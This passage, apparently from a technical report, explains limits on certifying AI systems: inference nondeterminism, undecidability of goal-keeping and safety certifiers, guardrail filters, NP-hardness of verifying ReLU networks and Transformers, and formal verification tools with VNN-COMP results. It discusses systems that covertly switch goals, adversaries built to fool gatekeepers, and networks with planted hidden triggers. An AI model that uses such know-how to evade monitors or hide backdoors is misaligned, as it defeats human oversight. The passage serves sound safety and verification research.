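The count assumed one state per input. This is not quite true on an ordinary server, even at a temperature of zero, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a toy computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 to 1,000, loses the other two fours in the same way, and ends with 1,000. If it adds in pairs, it rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, adds 4 + 4 = 8 to get 1,008, and rounds that to 1,010.

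Servers switch between such orders all the time, because they save time by processing requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the chip has spare processors and splits the sum between two of them, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor does a whole sum, adding a + b + c + d in sequence. More precise number formats make the differences smaller, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that they don't guarantee identical results.

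A tiny difference can change the text when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case to the 280th token of a reply, where one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token moved ahead, so every later token followed different text.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

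Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between repeated runs of the same prompt to changes in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's thousands of processors finish. That could not be the main cause, because the same multiplication of two large tables, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical bits every time. The server is deterministic if all simultaneous requests count as input, but a user can neither see nor control the other requests. Qi and colleagues later found an exception. With a standard attention routine on one type of chip, repeated runs of a single prompt differed even when it was alone in its batch.

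### Repeatability and its limits

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the routines that add up long rows of numbers so that they use the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. They had taken 55 seconds before the lab improved the new attention routine.

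The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast routines are repeatable on their own, but servers lose this repeatability by choosing between them according to the batch. Their system fixes the choice in advance and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server. Without such a measure, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Zhao and colleagues instead fill each batch to a constant size while the model writes its reply.

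*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) shows how much this matters for assessing safety. Suzuki asked language models whether documents on blood glucose meters met given requirements. He sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes, five times a day for two days. All 14 services varied their output for at least one prompt, and 12 varied their verdict, such as "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in another. Much of this variation may be deliberate randomness, because eight services rejected a temperature of zero and four ignored it. Suzuki therefore also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one server with eight requests at a time. When the server added numbers in a fixed order, each prompt produced the same output every time, across 350 outputs. Without the fixed order, the output varied for 58 of the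 70 prompts and the verdict for five. The fixed order made the run 18% longer.

Existing "deterministic" modes are not always deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of two widely used serving programs and found mismatches on a small Gemma model in all four configurations, for example when the server processed a prompt in pieces instead of all at once. They then built a server and proved that it is deterministic. Like the adder's proof, theirs is by induction, but over the steps of the server. If every stored key and value equals what a fresh computation would give, the next step preserves that equality, whatever other requests are in the batch. The guarantee holds for one model on one fixed set-up, and Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also excludes changes of hardware and software. Chips of different generations can add the same numbers differently inside their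 multiplication units, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

Even random sampling can be repeated, because computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed. With the same seed, the same scores and a fixed order of addition, a model produces the same text again. Engineers can therefore satisfy the assumption of one state per input if they treat the seed as part of the input and record every tool result. After an accident, investigators could recompute every activation that led to it. Developers who update a model could also tell a real change in its answers from ordinary variation, which is Suzuki's main reason for wanting repeatability.

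None of this shows what the model will do with an untried prompt. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. The altered two-unit network from the earlier example returns 2.6183 every time its input is 0.6183, but this repeatability doesn't help a tester who has never tried that input. If a language model is repeatable, a test result for one prompt holds whenever that prompt is run again on the same set-up. For almost all of the 10^5,000 others, developers must either run the model or prove something that covers many prompts at once.

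## What undecidability and complexity results rule out

Developers who want one proof to cover many prompts would like a program that finds such proofs. But if AI systems can be arbitrary programs, no single program can take a description of each one and correctly report, in finite time, whether it is safe. The theorems behind this limit concern one procedure that must handle every possible case, while a certifier judges particular systems. The theorems therefore don't show that nobody can certify an advanced AI system, although some writers conclude this from them.

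### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 stops, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose an algorithm D could correctly determine whether any program halts on any given input. A program is text, so it can serve as its own input. We could then write a program G that takes any program p, uses D to check whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. If D returns "halts", G loops for ever, and if D returns "runs for ever", G stops. If G is given its own text, D's answer about G will be wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

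Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result about halting to every property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. One example is the property "outputs 7 for at least one input". Given a program p and an input x, one can build a new program that runs p on x, discards any output, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 only if p halts on x, so a method for detecting the 7 would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple text search can check.

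### A system that changes its goal

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, apply this reasoning to an AI system that is supposed to keep an authorised goal for ever. Their theorem concerns deterministic systems with finite descriptions. Each step takes a finite computation, but memory and running time have no limit. The proof builds one such system, S, from any program P and input x:

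1. S has a switch z, which is 0 at the start. While z is 0, S pursues the authorised goal, and when z is 1, it pursues a different one.
2. At each step, S simulates one more instruction of P on x in its memory and then acts on its current goal.
3. If the simulated program has halted, S sets z to 1 and leaves it there.

S therefore keeps its goal for ever exactly when P never halts. If a certifier could take the description of any system and always give the right verdict in finite time, anyone could solve the halting problem by building S from P and x and submitting it. The verdict "keeps its goal" would mean that P never halts. The halting problem is unsolvable, so no such certifier exists. Combining several automatic verifiers would not help, because a single computer could run them all.

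Developers could nevertheless predict the state of S at any given step. To learn z at step one million, they would run a copy for a million steps. But they lack a general method for showing that z is 0 at every step. An infinite list of states would contain the answer, but nobody could finish reading it. For the 64-bit adder, by contrast, a short proof covered every addition, although nobody knew in advance which carries would occur.

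Li and colleagues infer that people must check AI systems during operation. This is sensible for a system that nobody can prove safe, but the theorem does not rule out proving some systems safe.

### Why no rulebook covers every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads the code and decides whether each program may run. One operation, called "opening the safe", is forbidden. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

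- The programs are deterministic and use a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
- The rules judge a program by what an observer can see it do and ignore its text.
- Each rule is finite, and each program it covers has a finite certificate that a computer can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, the rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete. The certificate for a forbidden program is the number of the step at which it opens the safe, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program that far. The rulebook of permitted programs cannot contain every safe program unless it also contains some unsafe ones. The proof again uses a program that simulates another and opens the safe if the other halts. This program is safe exactly when the other never halts. If every safe program and no unsafe one had a certificate, running the simulation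 while searching for a certificate would solve the halting problem.

Neither rulebook can be complete for two other rules. A confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. A responsiveness rule requires it to answer every request eventually. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation of the responsiveness rule. No number of past answers proves that the next request will get one, either.

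One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture is unproved. Nobody therefore knows whether the program is safe, even though it is only a few lines long, anyone can understand it completely, and it passed every test of up to a million steps.

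For every correct rulebook, the theorem also yields a specific safe program that the rulebook omits. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the certificate would be wrong. A correct rulebook therefore has no such certificate, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is correct can work out that the program is safe, even though the rulebook doesn't certify it. They can add the program to the rulebook, but the longer rulebook then omits another program of the same kind.

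### Language models and their filters

A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each new token on a text of a given length, so producing one token always ends. Unlimited computation becomes possible when a model writes intermediate steps and reads them again. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common type of Transformer can perform any computation this way if it has unlimited room to write and information about the relative positions of tokens. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports that even language models with random weights meet the conditions for performing any computation, so the ability does not come from training.

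The theorems about arbitrary programs therefore apply to idealised language models, but V4-Flash is not one, because it stops at a million tokens. The theorems apply more directly to the code that AI agents write and run, because ordinary programming languages can express any computation, although real computers still limit time and memory.

Undecidability also limits the filters that providers apply to a model's output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether running it would delete files. A filter that blocks all programs that would delete files therefore also blocks infinitely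 many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because infinitely many texts can still be a tiny share of what people request.

Such a rule is much easier to enforce while a program runs. A monitor that can see and block every action only has to intercept each command to delete a file, so nobody has to predict whether the program will ever issue one. An exact filter also exists in principle if the texts have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many.

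### What the theorems leave open

Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For a single system, either the trivial algorithm that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" is right. The difficulty is knowing which, and people can sometimes find out by proving something about that system. Engineers can prove an adder correct without solving the halting problem. The theorems do not settle whether anyone can find a comparable proof for a particular large model.

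The problem can also become decidable if a certifier accepts only a restricted class of systems. For example, programs that load a number and return it are all safe, and the certifier can recognise them from their text. This approach is practical only if a class simple enough to check also contains useful systems.

Another way to deal with undecidability is to allow the verdict "don't know". The Linux operating system takes this approach with eBPF programs, small extensions that run in its core. A verifier accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle tried similar cautious methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The methods determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and made no errors.

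Longer programs can run for more steps before doing something unsafe. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but missed 30.2% of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Hard cases are therefore rare among random programs of this size. But a trained AI system is not a random program, and someone trying to deceive a gatekeeper will write a hard case on purpose.

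Developers can also design systems to be checkable. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Developers must then write programs that they can prove safe. A certification body can reasonably demand this because it does not owe every applicant a certificate. Pérez-Acle argues more generally that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains everything it is obliged to admit and nothing forbidden, even if the list leaves out other harmless programs.

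### Finite machines and the cost of certainty

The theorems about halting assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of states. Observing it for that long would show everything it will ever do, so every question about its future behaviour is decidable in principle.

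Even a machine with 100 bits of memory, about as much as a twelve-letter word takes up, can run for 2^100 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^30, before it repeats a state. At a billion steps per second, this takes about 40 trillion years.

Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can always be right and also finish sooner, for every program, by reading the code than by running it. Suppose the rule is that a program must not open the safe within its first T steps. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Either verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, which is about as long as running it would take.

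Pérez-Acle built such adversaries for eight checkers, with limits between 8 and 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated a program for the full time classified its own adversary correctly. This is a worst-case result, and a system that does not contain its certifier's software may be much easier to check.

### Networks of ReLU units

A network without loops always finishes after the same number of operations. Its inputs may be any of infinitely many real numbers, but each ReLU unit either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units do which, the network is a linear formula. Efficient algorithms can then decide whether a forbidden output is possible, as they can for a network with no ReLU units, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes. Checking every pattern would therefore settle the question. The two-unit network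 has four patterns, but a network with 300 units has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in this class. Nobody has found a quick algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

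The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. One puzzle is to make all three of these statements true:

- A or B
- not A, or B, or not C
- not B, or C, or D

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network can compute "not A" as 1 − A, and "A or B" as

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

which is 0 if both are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Statements with three parts work in the same way. The network adds up the three results, so the output reaches 3 only if all the statements are true, as they are when B and C are both 1. A quick method for deciding whether any network of this kind can reach a given output would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

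The inputs of a network can be fractions, though, and this allows false solutions. Nothing can make both "A or A" and "not A or not A" true, but with A = 0.5 the formula gives 1 for each. The network therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part in the original proof did not do this. They replaced it with one that computes

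|A − 1/2| − 1/2

which is zero only for A = 0 and A = 1. It is the familiar two-unit network, shifted by a half. Katz and colleagues also repaired their proof in a later version. Sälzer and Lange went on to show that the problem stays as hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, however many other units there are.

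These results concern the search for a violation, meaning an input that produces a forbidden output. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that input. A certifier usually wants to know that no such input exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this task is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers. No known form of proof is always short for coNP-hard tasks, so a proof of safety may have to be vastly longer than the description of the network.

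These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues also proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Hard cases can also be created deliberately. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, the trainer of certain kinds of network can plant flaws that no efficient procedure can find, even with full access to the weights.

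### Transformers

With a Transformer, the text can also vary in length. Suppose a Transformer approves or rejects written requests, and a certifier wants to know whether it would wrongly approve any text. Whether an algorithm can always find out depends on how long the text may be and how precisely the network stores its numbers. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but theorists often assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that exact real numbers are widely considered unrealistic, and that a fixed number of bits prevents a Transformer from spreading its attention evenly over ever longer texts.

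| Precision of the numbers | Length of the text | Can one algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | No |
| Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | No |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes, at exponential cost or worse in the hardest cases |
| Any that a computer can handle | Limited | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |

Most of these answers come from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024), which studies Transformers that classify a text. It leaves out designs that also generate text, because some of these can perform any computation and almost every question about them is undecidable. With a limit on the text's length, the problem is NP-complete if we measure the computation needed against the limit itself. It is much harder if we measure against the number of digits in the limit, because that number is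 far smaller (a limit of 1,000,000 has only seven digits).

Questions about even very simple Transformers can be undecidable when precision has no fixed limit. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with two attention layers and no information about token order. Such a network can count how often each token occurs and compare polynomials in those counts. For example, it might approve a text exactly when x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. A text with three a's and two b's qualifies, because 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. The network therefore approves at least one text only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for all polynomial equations, so no algorithm can decide for all networks of this kind whether they approve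 any text.

With a fixed number of bits, the problem becomes decidable but can take extremely long to solve. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) showed this in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* for a simplified Transformer in which each token attends to exactly one other, and their results carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic. A small network of this type can check that a text counts correctly in binary from 0000 to 1111. It uses attention to find the previous number and checks that the new one is one larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues stacked such counters to build networks whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the size of the network grows only as a power of n. For n = 10, this is about 10^308 symbols. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a network accepts any text takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

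No user could enter a text of that length, so a limit of a million tokens excludes these extreme cases. Questions about a deployed model's replies are decidable in principle, because the model has a token limit and a fixed number of bits. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since even the permitted texts are far too many to try one by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that verification tools have made substantial progress on simpler networks, while Transformers remain largely out of reach. They also show that it is just as hard in the worst case to decide whether two Transformers accept exactly the same texts. Developers who want to keep a certificate after an update therefore cannot count on a general test of whether the new version behaves like the old one.

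### Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot fully predict a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals. A person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions and would then be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any person.

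This argument is persuasive for a person who has only their own mind to work with, but it fails for developers who can run a copy of a deterministic system on the same input, because they learn each decision in advance without becoming any smarter. Pérez-Acle proved a rigorous counterpart to the intuition that a predictor has to match what it predicts. A checker that is always right about every program with m bits of memory needs more than roughly m bits itself. But a much smaller proof may be enough for a single program.

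Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem and to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict what it will do more quickly than going through its steps. If large AI models are irreducible, developers can learn a model's internal states only by running it. This would be a serious objection to the demand that developers predict every state in every situation.

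It can be possible to prove that all of a system's states have some property even when nobody can predict those states without running the system. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. If someone applies it a billion times, each time to the previous result, nobody knows a way to find the last result without computing the ones before it. Yet the function's design guarantees that every result has exactly 256 bits.

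Similarly, we can guarantee that a chess program will never make an illegal move without predicting which moves it will make. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make in each position. They could predict only that it would try to win. But if a chess program chooses each move from a correct list of legal moves, it will never make an illegal one in any game, however much better it plays than its developers. It is much harder to find a property this simple that also rules out harm.

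In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and having it obey safety requirements in all possible scenarios, and argues from the halting problem and related results that such control is impossible. This definition treats the two kinds of knowledge as one, but a system can meet a requirement without being predictable. For example, a chess program can keep to the rules even if no one can predict its moves. Haider accepts that formal verification remains useful even if it cannot guarantee absolute correctness.

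Yampolskiy similarly concedes that the argument does not exclude statistical predictions that are better than chance, and that people can often predict the outcome of a physical process without knowing what each atom does. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small details. *Unpredictability of AI* also quotes a principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing the other's exact future actions.

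The paper concludes that unpredictability means "100% safe AI" can never be achieved, but that people can still build safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. Certifiers who accept some rate of failure don't require 100% safety, only predictions about the particular hazards on their list. These can be much easier to make than a prediction of everything the system will do.

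## Proving a property for every input: formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification starts from a neural network's finished weights and tries to prove that the network satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set. Programmers can ensure that a chess program obeys the rules by having it pick each move from a list of legal moves. A neural network usually has no such built-in guarantee, because nobody writes its weights by hand.

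### A proof for the two-unit network

For the two-unit network, with h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x) and y = h1 + h2, the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Here h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation leaves out that h1 and h2 depend on the same x and cannot both be 1.

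Splitting on the sign of x brings that fact back:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then h1 is at most 1 and h2 is 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Every permitted input falls under one of these cases, so the specification holds. Someone who has read the proof knows that h1 won't exceed 1, but not what it will be when the next input arrives.

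Splitting can produce too many cases to check. A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the range in question. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can require up to 2^n. Suppose a larger network consists of n copies of the two-unit network, each with its own input, and adds up their outputs. The specification is that the total never exceeds n + 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a limit of 2n, and splitting on the sign of one input lowers the limit by 1. The proof therefore has to split on all n signs, which makes 1,024 cases for ten copies and about 10^30 for a hundred. Some methods avoid such growth for many networks, but probably none avoids it for every network, because the general problem is NP-complete.

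### Searching for a counterexample with Reluplex

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that looks for an input that breaks the specification. The program is an SMT solver, which decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. For the two-unit network, the conditions are that x is between −1 and 1, that h1 and h2 are the values the network computes from x, and that h1 + h2 is greater than 1.5. If no values satisfy all of these conditions, the specification holds.

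All these conditions are linear except the max operations. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure that handles linear conditions well. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU unit's input and output, then repairs it later. On the two-unit network, it might begin with x = 0, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6. The sum is 1.6, as a counterexample requires, but both units should be 0 when x is 0. Raising x to 1 corrects only h1, and lowering it to −0.6 corrects only h2. When repairs like these keep failing, the solver considers one unit's active and inactive cases separately and finds a contradiction in each.

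For many networks, repairs settle most units and the solver has to split on only a few. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that most of the problem's difficulty comes from the ReLU conditions, and that Reluplex can often ignore many of them. Earlier solvers quickly ran into exponential growth. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex let researchers verify networks about ten times as large as before.

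### Linear bounds and CROWN

Another way to avoid splits is to keep track of how each unit depends on the input. A method called CROWN does this with straight lines. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU unit can be anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's graph. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe, CROWN works backwards from the output and chains these inequalities together until it has a linear limit in terms of the original input.

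In the two-unit network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so

h1 ≤ (x + 1) / 2

h2 ≤ (−x + 1) / 2

When CROWN adds these, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the specification without any split. For the hundred copies, the same calculation shows in one pass that the total is at most 100, whereas interval arithmetic needed 10^30 cases.

The lower limit depends on the choice of slopes. A slope of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2 gives y ≥ x, which would allow an output of −1. A slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. A successor called α-CROWN adjusts each unit's slope to make the limits as tight as it can.

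The advantage over intervals grows with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they split a verification between two graphics chips and used intervals for some of the intermediate limits to reduce communication between the chips. In a network with two layers of 256 units, the lower limit on the output shifted by less than a ten-millionth. With four layers it shifted by 5.64, and with six by 792. The looser limits are still correct, but they are too loose to prove anything useful.

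Straight lines cannot follow the bend in a ReLU exactly, so CROWN can also fail to prove a true property. Albarghouthi writes that methods of this general kind work well in practice but can make "stupid mistakes" because they allow for outputs that the network never produces.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound program first computes bounds on the network's output over the whole set of inputs. If these don't prove the specification, it tests a few inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input range or by fixing an undecided unit as on in one part and off in the other, and repeats the process on each part. Bounds are tighter on smaller parts, so many parts soon need no further work.

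All 201 evenly spaced tests missed the altered network's hidden trigger at 0.6183. Suppose a program instead repeatedly halves the range, tests the midpoint, and uses interval arithmetic to compute output limits for both halves. The first midpoint, 0, is harmless. The program can rule out the whole left half, because no input below 0 is close enough to 0.6183 to activate the trigger. The next midpoint is 0.5, and the program rules out everything from 0 to 0.5. After eight more cuts, only the inputs between about 0.6172 and 0.6191 remain. The midpoint of that range gives an output of about 2.35, which violates the specification. The program needs only eleven tests to find the trigger because it uses the limits to rule out the rest of the range.

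The search was short because the network has only one input. A small colour image consists of about 3,000 numbers, and halving the range of each number once would create 2^3,000 parts. Programs for image networks therefore usually split on units instead. The best-known one, α,β-CROWN, builds each decision about a unit into its linear limits, so a graphics chip can work on thousands of parts at once.

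In exact arithmetic, all these methods are sound, meaning that they never give a proof of a false property. Only some of them always reach an answer.

| Method | Does it always reach an answer? | Result for the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | No | "Unknown", since y could be as high as 2 |
| Reluplex | Yes, given enough time | Proved after a split |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | No | Proved without a split |
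| Branch and bound | Yes for ReLU networks, given enough time | Proved, after one split if it uses intervals |

"Enough time" can mean longer than anyone is prepared to wait, so in practice these programs also run into time limits and return "unknown".

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. A network takes five numbers describing the situation of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

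One of the researchers' ten properties requires a network to advise a strong right turn whenever the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A property like this covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in a region. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

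The networks have since become a standard test for new verification programs. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, a French program called PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. SuperSimple, which its developer kept basic as a teaching aid, solved 92 of the 186.

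### What the programs can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks, has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main part, plus nine sets in an additional part. In 2026 the organisers listed 13 programs, and the main part grew to 24 sets with 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Programs gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. They ran on rented cloud machines with at most one graphics chip.

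α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a recorded error. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The results for a few of the sets show what kinds of network the programs can handle:

| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
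|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small image Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

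The 94% figure depends on which problems are included. Nearly a third come from the sentence classifier, which is tiny, and without it the figure is 91%. The people who propose the problems also select them. Some remove problems that a basic method can solve, and all have to choose problems worth attempting within the time limit. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely a verifier is to succeed on a network that a company wants verified.

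The result for VGG-16 shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. If only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most units keep the same sign, which leaves few undecided.

Even networks trained to be verifiable can be hard to verify. One of the organisers trained several image classifiers to withstand small changes to a picture, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds to check each image. One network classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and the program could prove for 66% of the images that no small change would alter the correct answer. It ran out of time on 658. A wider version of the network classified 85.4% correctly, but the program could certify only 60.3% and ran out of time on 1,433.

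Verification programs also contain ordinary bugs, so a program can wrongly report "proved" even when its method is sound. The organisers include problems whose answers they know in advance, such as logical puzzles written as ReLU networks, and networks with hidden, hard-to-find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main part, on a network with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Users can easily check a counterexample, but they have to take a bare "proved" on trust. In the long run, the organisers want programs to supply each proof in a form that separate software can check.

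### Small changes to one input, and all inputs

Most of the image problems concern a local property. The program takes one picture and has to prove that the classification stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount, often one step on a scale of 255. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look the same to a person. Developers who have proved this for 10,000 test images know what happens in 10,000 tiny regions, but have no guarantee for the next photograph a camera takes.

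Proofs about the regions around test inputs can miss the hidden trigger. The 201 test inputs are spaced 0.01 apart. If x can change by up to 0.001 around each one, the altered network's output stays below 1.5 in all 201 regions, so a verifier could prove every one of these local properties. However, the output reaches 2.6183 between two of the regions.

A global property covers the whole set of inputs that can occur. The proof for the two-unit network was global. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems called cersyve, which asks for something similar from controllers of moving systems. Each network marks certain states of the system, for instance certain combinations of position and speed, as safe. The program has to prove two things for every state within the stated limits:

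- Every state that the network marks as safe meets the safety requirements.
- From every such state, the controller's next step leads to another state that the network marks as safe.

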